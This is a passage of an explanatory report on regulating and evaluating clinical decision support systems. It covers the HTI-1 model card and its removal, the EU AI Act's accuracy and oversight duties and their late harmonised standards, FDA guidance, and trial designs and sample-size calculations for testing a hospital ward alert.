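| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness in the developer's data and in outside data, and any studies of patient outcomes |
| Monitoring | 4 | How often someone checks validity and fairness, and the results in local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the alert, and how it corrects problems |

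The software had to present the attributes in plain language, on screen or through a link, as HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the list, often called a "model card", to a nutrition label. The list was more specific than Article 13 about external validation, funding and monitoring, but a supplier could mark some attributes, including those on external validation, as unavailable. Users could therefore learn whether an outside test existed, but HTI-1 did not require anyone to carry one out.

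In December 2025, ONC proposed to abolish the model card in a further rule, HTI-5. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The proposal would also have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026).

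The final rule of October 2026 was much narrower than ONC's proposal, removing 14 criteria instead of 34 (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*). It still removed the model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the rule ends both the 31 attributes and a separate duty on developers to manage the risks of predictive tools. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, with a few provisions following on 1 January 2027 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*). From then on, American hospitals that want the 31 attributes will generally have to ask for them. FDA rules still apply to tools that are medical devices, which would include the hospital alert.

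ONC's reasons for the removal included the cost of compliance and the observation that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care. Most public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the main readers were a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams, and Nonalgorithmic agrees. They seem right. Low readership on the ward is good evidence against showing 31 items to a nurse during care, but it is weak evidence about their value to a committee that reads them once before buying software for the whole hospital.

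Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every update. A large hospital group could probably insist on this, but a small hospital has less bargaining power. Suppliers may also answer each customer in a different format, which would make comparison harder.

### Does the document inform anyone?

Auditors can measure documentation in three ways, each harder than the last. *Presence* is whether the document or section exists. *Completeness* is the share of applicable items that the supplier has answered. *Comprehension* is what readers can correctly state or do after reading the document.

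How complete a card is depends on what counts as an answer. Suppose the alert's card has 25 useful entries, four marked "not available" and two blanks. It is 81% complete if only useful entries count and 94% complete if "not available" counts too. Both figures give the developer's address the same weight as the alert's sensitivity, so an auditor should list the missing items as well as count them.

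Older studies found large gaps in model documentation. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor* (Lu et al., 2022) compared the documentation of 12 models from the health records company Epic with published reporting guidelines. The typical model's documentation covered less than half of the applicable items. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards* (Liang et al., 2024) examined model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most often and seldom filled in the sections on limitations and evaluation.

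Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 models that had sparse cards or none, and downloads of those models then rose moderately. This hints that people choosing a model read cards, or at least prefer models that have them. It doesn't show that they understood the cards or made better choices.

A hospital could test comprehension by giving the instructions to 30 nurses, withholding them from another 30, and asking both groups how many of every ten alerts are right. If 21 nurses with the instructions and 18 without them correctly answer "about three", the difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −14 to +34. The hospital could not conclude that the nurses had learned anything from the instructions, even though 70% of those who received them answered correctly. Questions about what to do in a given situation, such as when the screen shows "no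 score available", would be more informative.

The main objection to judging transparency by paperwork is that a document can contain every required item and leave its reader no better informed. One cause is length, because Article 13 asks for information that is both *concise* and *complete*. These aims conflict, and a supplier worried about liability will probably prefer completeness. An entry can also be true but uninformative. If a nurse asks "why did you just do that?" and the screen displays "the score passed the threshold", the system arguably has the feature that IEEE 7001 requires at level 3, even though the nurse already knew the answer.

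IEEE 7001's definition of transparency partly addresses this objection, because it requires information to be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour and meaningful to its audience. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) suggests judging disclosures by the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation, which are to give enough information but not too much, and to be truthful, relevant and clear. These maxims are sensible guidance for editing, but two assessors could easily disagree about whether a page is "clear", so a comprehension test is useful because it gives them results they can count.

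More disclosure can also do harm. Winfield and colleagues point out that it can conflict with security and privacy, and that explanations can make users overconfident. A log detailed enough for the investigator contains patients' readings, so the hospital has to restrict who can see it. A one-page summary is enough for the nurse if it covers what the alert detects, how often it is wrong and when not to rely on the absence of an alert. The full file can be available to the purchasing committee.

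Even excellent documentation can't replace access to records of actual use. Nonalgorithmic describes WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments before Medicare pays for them. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, which rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The reviewers therefore reversed about 58% of the cases the AI had not approved (22 of every 38), a rate no supplier could have documented before the pilot began. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had to sue to obtain the pilot's records.

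## Which criteria are binding, and are the standards finished?

Most of the criteria described so far bind a supplier only if a contract or a law refers to them. In the European Union, the AI Act makes accuracy, robustness, human oversight and transparency (Article 13) legal duties for high-risk systems. The Act states these duties broadly and leaves the detail to European standards. By late October 2026, the EU's Official Journal had cited only one of those standards, which covers suppliers' quality management. The standards on accuracy and robustness were the furthest behind.

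### From a legal duty to a presumption of conformity

The EU has regulated many products in this way since 1985. Legislators set "essential requirements", and standards bodies work out the technical details. The European Commission described the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For the AI Act, it has six steps:

1. The law sets the requirements. Those for high-risk systems are mainly in Articles 9 to 15, and Article 17 adds a quality management system.
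2. The Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards, and they accept or refuse.
3. Experts in their joint committee, JTC 21, draft each standard. Anyone can comment during a public enquiry, after which the national members normally hold a formal vote.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and its own request.
5. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.
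6. A provider that follows the cited standard gets a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers.

After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

Suppliers don't have to use harmonised standards. A supplier that uses its own methods must still meet the Act's requirements, but has to convince the authorities of this without the presumption of conformity. Breaching the requirements can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

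The current request, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), lists accuracy and robustness as separate areas. It calls for test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, but sets no numerical thresholds. Each standard must include an Annex Z that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements and lists any relevant requirements it doesn't cover. A hospital whose supplier claims to follow "a harmonised standard" should read that annex first, because the standard may not cover how many patients the alert catches.

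### Which decision support systems are high-risk?

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The ward alert is high-risk for the first reason, as a medical device that an independent body has to assess before sale. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples. Annex III also covers systems that help public authorities decide who gets benefits, and systems that triage emergency patients.

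Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. The provider has to intend the system for at least one of four kinds of task:

| Exempt task | Example |
| --- | --- |
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents by type |
| Improving the result of work a person has already finished | Polishing the wording of a letter |
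| Detecting departures from earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it | Checking whether a teacher's marks depart from the usual pattern |
| Preparing for an assessment | Translating or indexing application files |

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things such as their health, finances or performance at work. Most systems that score individuals do this. A system that scores credit or ranks job applicants therefore stays high-risk even if a person makes every final decision. The exemption doesn't apply to the ward alert either, because Article 6(3) covers only systems listed in Annex III.

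Summaries are harder to classify. A language model that condenses job applications seems to do preparatory work, much like translation, but its omissions can affect the decisions of a recruiter who reads only the summaries. A summary that comments on a candidate's strengths is probably profiling. The provider classifies the system first and has to document its judgement before selling the system, although an authority can dispute it later. Providers therefore have a reason to describe their software as preparatory. One way to test that description is to give some recruiters the summaries and others the full files, and see how often their choices differ.

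### What Articles 14 and 15 leave open

Article 15 requires systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Backups and fail-safe plans are possible ways to achieve this.

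Systems that keep learning after sale must also remove or reduce feedback loops. Suppose the ward alert retrains itself every month. If a nurse responds to an alert and the patient gets treatment and does not deteriorate, the software learns that readings like this patient's were harmless, so the alert could become less accurate as nurses respond better.

None of these provisions specifies whether 80% sensitivity is enough. Article 15 requires the supplier to declare a figure and be able to justify it as appropriate. It doesn't specify which measure to use, so a supplier could choose overall accuracy, which can be high even for an alert that never goes off if the event it should detect is rare. The Commission tries to prevent this in its request by defining accuracy as the system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed. It warns against confusing this with "statistical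 accuracy", which is only one possible measure.

Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system
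- intervene or stop it safely

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The power to override an output helps with false alerts more than with misses. The nurse can disregard any of the 950 false alerts but has no output to reject for the 100 patients the alert misses. To find those patients, the nurse has to know the system's limits and keep checking people who haven't triggered an alert. Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and no expected override rate. The Polish clerks had the formal power to override profiles but did so for fewer than 1 in 100. Whether their scheme would have satisfied Article 14 depends on how strictly one reads "effectively". The draft European standard on human oversight includes a test for automation bias, which could make that word easier to apply.

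There is a good case for leaving minimum performance figures out of the law. A sensitivity of 80% may be acceptable for an alert system on a ward where nurses also make regular rounds, but not where they rely on the alert alone. A single legal minimum could not suit both wards, let alone credit scoring.

The standards may not supply the numbers either. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, says JTC 21's standards focus on procedure and documentation. It suggests a benchmarking institute to take up questions that the committee avoids or answers inadequately, and "common specifications", technical rules that the European Commission can adopt itself. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no current plans for them but might issue guidance to fill gaps, and that it would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review.

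Under the Commission's checklist for that review, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. Letting each provider choose any measure and any level would make this hard to achieve. When officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems was the level of detail in the technical requirements. A standard could narrow the choice considerably without setting a required sensitivity, for example by requiring every alert supplier to report sensitivity and positive predictive value at the chosen threshold, with confidence intervals and a written justification.

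### Later deadlines and late standards

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new timetable. The rules for the uses in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, including the ward alert, from 2 August 2028. The 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates, from August 2026 and August 2027 respectively, partly because the standards were late. CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline in April 2025. In June 2025 the Commission gave them until the end of August, and they missed that deadline too.

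A system already on the market before its deadline generally comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities have their own final deadline. An alert that a private hospital buys in 2027 might therefore stay outside Articles 14 and 15 for years, so the hospital would be wise to write the requirements it cares about into the contract.

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the European standards as they stood in July 2026. Later entries from the German standards institute, DIN, and drafts such as CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) bring the picture closer to the end of the year:

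| Area of the Commission's request | Main standard | Latest known state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Sent to public enquiry in May 2026 |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | In development in July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | DIN lists a draft dated January 2027 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | German enquiry closed on 7 October 2026 |
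| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | DIN project began on 4 August 2026 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | DIN project began on 4 August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development in July 2026 |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published, and cited in October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development in July 2026 |

"EN" marks a finished European standard and "prEN" a draft. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October 2026. This standard covers the provider's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products, so following it gives the provider no presumption of conformity with Article 15.

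The logging draft better shows how a standard can make a broad duty checkable. The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Under CEN's draft, providers decide how much the system has to record by examining the dangerous situations they have identified. If the possible harm is irreversible, the logs have to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For the ward alert, where the harm may be a death, that could mean keeping them until an investigation is over. The draft also defines an "event" to include an expected change that does not occur, which matters when someone investigating a cardiac arrest mainly needs to know why no alert went off.

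However, the draft relies on three other documents for some of its requirements, and all three were unfinished in May 2026.

### How one framework became five parts

JTC 21 first planned a single "AI trustworthiness framework" for five of the ten areas: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts, describes that plan. The committee then divided the framework more than once:

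- An early Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight together, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*, an entry from the Serbian standards institute.
- In May 2025 DIN listed accuracy and robustness together as Part 2.
- In March 2026 ISS listed transparency and human oversight together as Part 3.
- By July 2026 Part 1 was logging, Part 2 transparency and Part 3 human oversight. Luxembourg's list had no part for accuracy or robustness.
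- On 4 August 2026 DIN opened separate projects for accuracy, as Part 4, and robustness, as Part 5.

The two newest parts began as separate projects in August 2026, though their subject was already on the committee's programme. The standards bodies' listings don't include a reason for the split. With the split, each part matches one area of the Commission's request, and a finished part no longer has to wait for an unfinished one. This helps the logging standard, but it doesn't help a hospital that wants to know how to test an alert with a broken sensor.

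The renumbering has also left DIN's listing for Part 2 with the wrong title. DIN still calls it "Accuracy and robustness", although the description below the title is about transparency, so anyone who orders by title will get the wrong standard.

EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long the remaining standards may take. CEN and CENELEC were about to open its public enquiry in late October 2025, and the Official Journal cited it a year later. On the same schedule, drafts on accuracy and robustness would have to reach enquiry by about December 2026 to be ready when the Annex III rules begin to apply. That seems unlikely, since it is only four months after the projects opened. For the ward alert, which has a later deadline, the drafts could reach enquiry as late as about August 2027. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, three months before the logging standard's listed publication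 date, so the Commission may have to extend the request again.

### Speed, influence and access

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC responded to the delay with what they called exceptional measures. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026. If a draft's public enquiry had a positive result, the members would skip the formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would then go into the *next* version of the standard.

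The argument for skipping a stage is that suppliers need something to follow before the rules apply. But if a nurses' organisation points out during the enquiry that a draft has no test for alerts that stop working unnoticed, and the draft passes, the first version will still lack that test. Suppliers who follow it could then get the presumption of conformity. The Commission could refuse to cite the standard, but that would bring back the delay. At least for standards that have yet to reach enquiry, the argument is weaker than it was in 2025, because the deadlines have moved to December 2027 and August 2028.

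The longer dispute is about who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) criticises legislators for leaving important details to standard-setting organisations. The group, which monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the standard-setting. It asked for public minutes and working documents, the names of the experts' employers and a list of the clients whom consultants represent.

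The European Commission made several points in reply:

- Technical standards need industry expertise, and companies are their main users.
- A questionnaire launched in March 2025 indicated that people from civil society, public authorities and universities, together with independents, made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.
- The conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups would exclude companies that provide AI systems.
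- Drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

The questionnaire does not settle the argument about influence. The Commission acknowledged that the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. "Independents" could include consultants who work for technology companies, so the complainant wanted to know who their clients were. A headcount also does not show who does most of the drafting. Publishing affiliations would let outsiders check the Commission's figure without excluding industry.

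In their reply, which the Commission attached, CEN and CENELEC relied on their internal rules, under which working documents stay within the cooperating bodies and everyone else can comment at the public enquiry. They also said they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, through a website, an online group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Outsiders have found this information hard to use. An article from the AI Standards Hub says that getting a clear picture meant relying on access to committee meetings or piecing together fragments of minutes and draft work programmes. Its author built a public website to track the standards.

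The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. Anjinho accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of their work before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make those bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. The Commission and the standards bodies had sent their replies before this decision, so they were not responding to her suggestions. An Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding.

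In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, since they form part of EU law. The Ombudsman noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court left open whether the same applies to minutes, agendas and lists of participants.

The ruling also helps only with standards cited in the Official Journal. DIN charges from €105.20 for the draft on human oversight. A hospital can afford that, but ten drafts at that price would cost over €1,000, not counting the other standards they refer to. Standards bodies earn money from these sales, and the Commission said it would have to assess how more disclosure would affect their business model. Public funding could replace some of the income. The EU already gives grants to groups that represent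 consumers, workers, small firms and the environment in standard-setting, including an average of €1.37 million a year for the consumer group ANEC.

*For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes intervening earlier, with an independent check that draft laws of this type don't delegate lawmaking to standards bodies. This addresses the underlying problem in Article 15. Choosing how to calculate a confidence interval is technical work, but deciding how many missed patients are "appropriate" is a judgement about acceptable harm, which a private committee has a weak claim to make.

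### The American approach

The United States has no general law like the AI Act. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and no authority certifies systems against it. It groups its suggestions under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", an organisation chooses suitable tests and documents the results. The organisation also decides how much risk to tolerate. A supplier that follows the framework therefore gets no equivalent of the EU's presumption of conformity.

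A law can still give such a framework some force. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 can protect a company from liability if it discovers its own violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

In medicine, the binding rules come from medical device law. Congress exempted some clinical decision support software in 2016, and the FDA explains the exemption in its January 2026 guidance. The guidance isn't binding, but the four conditions it interprets are in the statute. The ward alert fails the condition on patterns, so no on-screen explanation could exempt it.

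For software that meets the other conditions, the result depends on whether a health professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the intended use, users and patients
- the inputs the software needs, and how good they have to be
- a plain-language account of how the software reaches its recommendations, the data behind it and the results of any clinical testing
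- the relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data

A doctor can check the reasoning behind a program's antibiotic suggestion if the program shows the laboratory result, cites the guideline it applied and warns that the record has no information on allergies, but not if it displays only a drug name and "87% match". The 2026 guidance also relaxed the FDA's position on software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

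Explanation has different legal effects in the United States and the EU. In the United States, software may fall outside device regulation if a doctor can check its recommendations. In the EU, software that is already high-risk must help people interpret its output, and doing this well does not remove the other duties. The exemption in Article 6(3) depends instead on how much the system influences the decision. The American test has the advantage that a reviewer can apply it by looking at the screen and the labelling, but it covers only whether a doctor could check the recommendation, not whether the doctor does. A doctor with forty patients may accept the antibiotic without opening the guideline, and the software would remain exempt.

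Since the ward alert is a device, its manufacturer needs the FDA's permission to sell it. For moderate-risk devices, manufacturers usually get this by showing that the product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. The FDA has no general minimum sensitivity for such software. The manufacturer's figures have to compare well with those of the older product, so a weak early alert can make approval easier for later ones.

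## How is a decision support system tested under real conditions?

A supplier can produce every accuracy figure in its file from stored records, without a nurse acting on an alert. But patients benefit only if a nurse notices the alert, goes to the bed and can do something useful in time.

Testers use six main methods to find out how a system will perform in real use. They can learn more from the methods lower in the table, but these generally take longer and affect more patients, so a careful hospital starts near the top and moves down only if the results are good.

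| Method | Procedure | Question it answers | Main source of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Validation on another site's records | Run the finished software on records from a hospital that had no part in building it | Does the model predict well for other patients? | Stored records are tidier than live data |
| Silent trial | Run the software on live data and hide its output | Does the model predict well here, on live data? | Nobody acts on the output |
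| Small supervised live trial | A few staff use the system while researchers watch | Can staff use it safely, and how does it change their work? | Few patients, and staff who know someone is watching |
| Before-and-after comparison | Compare outcomes before and after the system starts | Did outcomes change? | Other things changed too |
| Stepped-wedge rollout | Wards start using the system on randomly chosen dates until all have it | Did the system cause the change? | Trends over time |
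| Cluster randomised trial | Randomly chosen wards get the system and the rest do not | Did the system cause the difference? | Too few wards, or staff who move between them |

In the technical report TR 24029-1, ISO/IEC define a field trial as a trial of a new system "in actual situations for which it is intended", possibly with a restricted group of users. According to a note, the situation includes the process of using the system. The last four methods in the table meet this definition. A silent trial arguably doesn't, because nobody uses the output. Field trials are common outside medicine too. The bibliography of ГОСТ Р's *Информационные технологии (ИТ). Интеллект искусственный. Оценка робастности нейронных сетей* (2022), the Russian edition of the report, includes field tests of automated border control at Stansted airport and of six decision support systems for timing fungicide sprays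 on Irish winter wheat.

The report's other methods include *a posteriori* testing, in which people assess outputs after the fact. Testers can combine this with any of the six methods. Doctors could, for example, review 100 of last month's alerts and decide whether each justified a visit. They should see each record only up to the time of the alert, since they may judge more harshly if they know the patient died. They also need a sample of patients who had no alert, because reviewing only alerts can't reveal the cases the system missed.

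ISO/IEC want testers to first write a protocol that sets out the objectives, design and proposed analysis, and refer them to the investigation plan that ISO 14155 requires for clinical trials of medical devices. Choosing the analysis in advance prevents the common error of comparing several outcomes and treating a chance difference as a real effect. If a hospital tests an alert by comparing five independent outcomes, such as deaths and cardiac arrests, and the alert affects none of them, there is still about a 23% chance that at least one difference will look statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold.

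### Other hospitals' records and silent trials

To validate the alert at another hospital, testers keep the software version and threshold unchanged and recalculate sensitivity, specificity and calibration from that hospital's records. If sensitivity is 65% instead of 80%, they learn this before any patient depends on the software.

Testing on stored records can make the software look better than it is, though. Suppose a nurse takes blood at 6 a.m. and the laboratory reports the result at 9 a.m. If the stored record shows only the 6 a.m. time, the test gives the software the result three hours earlier than a real ward could. A silent trial avoids this error because the software receives the data as they arrive. It also shows how often the data feed fails and how many alerts to expect. If the hospital's 10,000 admissions are spread over a year, 1,350 alerts come to nearly four a day.

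A silent trial, in which nobody responds to the alerts, can measure the model's accuracy better than live use because the alerts can't change the outcomes. Suppose the alert goes live and nurses prevent 40 of the 400 deteriorations that it correctly predicts. Those 40 patients now look like false alerts, so the share of alerts that are right appears to fall from 30% to 27%, and sensitivity from 80% to 78%.

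A silent trial cannot measure how alerts change nurses' decisions, because the nurses don't see them. Suppose the trial confirms that the alert goes off for 400 of the 500 deteriorating patients, and the ward notes show that nurses had already called a doctor for 300 of those 400, leaving 100 whom the alert might help. If nurses respond in time to 60 of these alerts, and early treatment prevents harm in a third of those patients, 20 patients benefit. If nurses respond to only 15 because false alerts have worn them out, five benefit. Some patients could be worse off if nurses check them less often when no alert has gone off. The silent trial would give the same results in all of these cases.

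Hiding the output raises an ethical problem when a researcher can see that a patient is in danger. Researchers can store the scores unread until the patients have gone home, or agree in advance when they may warn the ward, although each warning slightly distorts the measurement. In both cases, patients should still receive all their usual care.

### The first live trial and DECIDE-AI

In a small live trial, 12 nurses on two wards might use the alert for a month, with a researcher on every shift and a senior doctor ready to step in. Such a trial can reveal that the alert sounds during handover, when nobody is free to respond, but it is too small to show that patients do better. If 20 of 200 patients come to serious harm, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 7% to 15%, too wide to detect a modest improvement.

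Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues published a guideline for reporting such trials, DECIDE-AI, in 2022, after consulting 151 experts. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Much of it is about the users, their workflow and errors:

| Subject | What the report should describe | Example for the ward alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | How the researchers recruited and trained them | Whether they were volunteers or the whole night staff |
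| Workflow | When staff used the system, who made the final decision and how the work changed | Whether nurses dropped a routine round |
| Actual use | How often staff used the system, and whether they used it as intended | How many alerts nurses opened, and how soon |
| Agreement | How often users followed the advice, and why they departed from it | Why nurses disregarded 45 of 135 alerts |
| Errors | How the researchers defined and found significant errors, how often these occurred and what harm they could do | Two nights without laboratory results |
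| Usability | How easy the system was to use, and how users improved with practice | Response times in the first and fourth weeks |
| Modifications | What changed in the system during the study, when and why | A new threshold on day 10 |

The entry on agreement shows that nurses disregarded 45 of 135 alerts, which doesn't necessarily mean they failed to use the system. If roughly seven alerts in ten are false, following every alert would be worse. The researchers need to find out what happened to the 45 patients. If two of them deteriorated, the nurses' judgement was much better than if 20 did.

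Like the ISO/IEC specifications on accuracy, DECIDE-AI sets no pass mark. It mainly helps readers judge whether a result is likely to apply to their own setting. For example, good results from 12 trained volunteers might not hold on a ward that relies on temporary staff.

### Did the system cause the change?

A before-and-after comparison is cheap because the hospital only needs its records from, say, the six months before and after the start date. But if the first period is winter and the second is summer, fewer patients may come to harm in the second anyway. Hospitals may also buy an alert after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better even without it.

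Testers can better judge the alert's effect by also tracking wards that don't have it. Suppose that over the same months, serious harm falls from 10% to 8% of patients on wards with the alert and from 10% to 8.5% on wards without it. Then the alert probably accounts for at most half a percentage point of the 2-point fall. Even this estimate is doubtful if managers gave the alert to their best-run wards first, so testers prefer to choose the wards at random.

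A stepped-wedge rollout suits a hospital that has already decided to install the system everywhere but can't do it all at once. Chance decides which wards go first:

| | Months 1–2 | Months 3–4 | Months 5–6 | Months 7–8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Group A** | Off | On | On | On |
| **Group B** | Off | Off | On | On |
| **Group C** | Off | Off | Off | On |

More wards have the alert in the later months, so any general improvement can look like a benefit of the alert. Suppose the alert has no effect, but better staffing reduces harm on every ward from 10% to 9%, 8% and then 7% over the four periods. Average harm is 9.3% with the alert off and 7.7% with it on, so the alert appears to reduce harm by 1.7 percentage points. Comparing wards in the same months removes this error. In months 3–4, for instance, harm is 9% in all three groups.

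A cluster randomised trial avoids most of this problem because it compares wards with and without the alert over the same period. A *cluster* is the group that testers randomise together, here a ward. Nurses who move between wards can still distort the comparison by taking new habits with them. Testers can randomise whole hospitals instead, but they will need many of them.

Randomising individual patients would be simpler, but it can bias the results because the same nurse looks after patients with and without the alert. If the nurse learns from the alert to take a rising breathing rate seriously, patients without it benefit too, and the trial underestimates the effect. If alerts draw the nurse away from patients who don't have them, those patients do worse than they would on an ordinary ward, and the trial overestimates the effect. Testers usually can't tell how far the two errors cancel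 out.

Randomising patients works better when one case teaches staff little about the next, as when software marks a suspicious spot on a single scan.

### How many wards does a trial need?

Suppose several hospitals test the alert on higher-risk wards, where 10% of patients come to serious harm, and want to be able to detect a fall to 8%. They accept a 5% chance of a false positive (*significance*) and want an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (*power*). If they could randomise patients individually, the number they would need in each arm of the trial is:

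n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance level and power. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.08, the formula gives about 3,200 patients per arm.

Patients on one ward share nurses, doctors and routines, so their outcomes are more alike than those of patients from different wards. The *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ, is the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between wards. With m patients on each ward, the sample has to grow by the *design effect*:

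1 + (m − 1)ρ

For wards of 100 patients and a within-ward correlation of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98. Each arm therefore needs about 9,600 patients, or 96 wards. The trial needs 192 wards in total, far more than one hospital has.

Adding patients on the same wards helps less than one might expect:

| Patients per ward | Wards per arm | Patients per arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 128 | 6,400 |
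| 100 | 96 | 9,600 |
| 500 | 71 | 35,500 |
| 1,000 | 68 | 68,000 |

The trial would need at least 65 wards per arm however long it ran, because a longer trial adds patients from the same wards but no information about other wards. The correlation is usually a guess based on earlier trials, but it strongly affects the number of wards needed. With 100 patients per ward, a correlation of 0.01 reduces that number to 64 per arm, while 0.05 raises it to 191.

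Ignoring the correlation leads to two errors. A trial with only 32 wards per arm would have the 3,200 patients that the first formula gives, but its power would be about 37% instead of 80%. If the testers also analysed those patients as independent, an alert with no effect would have about a 26% chance of producing a "significant" result instead of 5%.

Randomising individual patients can require a larger trial than randomising clusters, because nurses may carry some of the alert's benefit over to patients without it. If they carry over half, the trial compares 8% with 9% and needs about 12,200 patients per arm, more than the 9,600 in the cluster trial. It also underestimates the benefit by half.

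A trial needs far fewer wards to detect a large effect. If the alert reduced harm from 10% to 5%, 13 wards per arm would be enough, though with so few wards the testers should add some to allow for chance differences between them. A hospital group that can't recruit 192 wards should state that its trial can detect only a large effect. If such a trial finds no significant difference, the alert might still prevent harm in one patient in 50.

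### Operational testing in the armed forces

American law defines *operational* testing as a field test of military equipment under realistic combat conditions, to determine whether it is effective and suitable for "typical military users". *Developmental* testing checks whether a product meets its technical specifications. For major weapons programmes, the law generally requires initial operational testing before full production. It also bars the contractor's employees from taking part in the test, except in roles they would have in combat. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a manual, DoDM 5000.101, on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

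Hospitals could easily adopt the rules on users and contractors. The test would then include temporary nurses and night shifts, and staff would get only the training the hospital plans to give everyone. The supplier's engineers would stay away unless they would normally be on call. Small supervised trials often break these rules for good safety reasons, so their results may be better than those the hospital gets later.

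Hospitals can learn more than armies about real outcomes from a field test, because they can count how many patients come to harm, whereas an army usually has to judge from exercises how a unit would do in a war. But an army is freer to create difficulties, such as jamming a sensor during an exercise.

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) proposes a longer path for military AI, with ten levels from first principles to monitoring in use. Early levels use sample or simulated data, and later ones integrate the system into its wider setting. Every level ends with a review and tests. The agency's working group warns that developers now build models in isolated test environments, on a few curated datasets and without considering the eventual users. The same criticism applies to a supplier that tests a hospital ward alert only on stored records.

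### What European law requires of a live test

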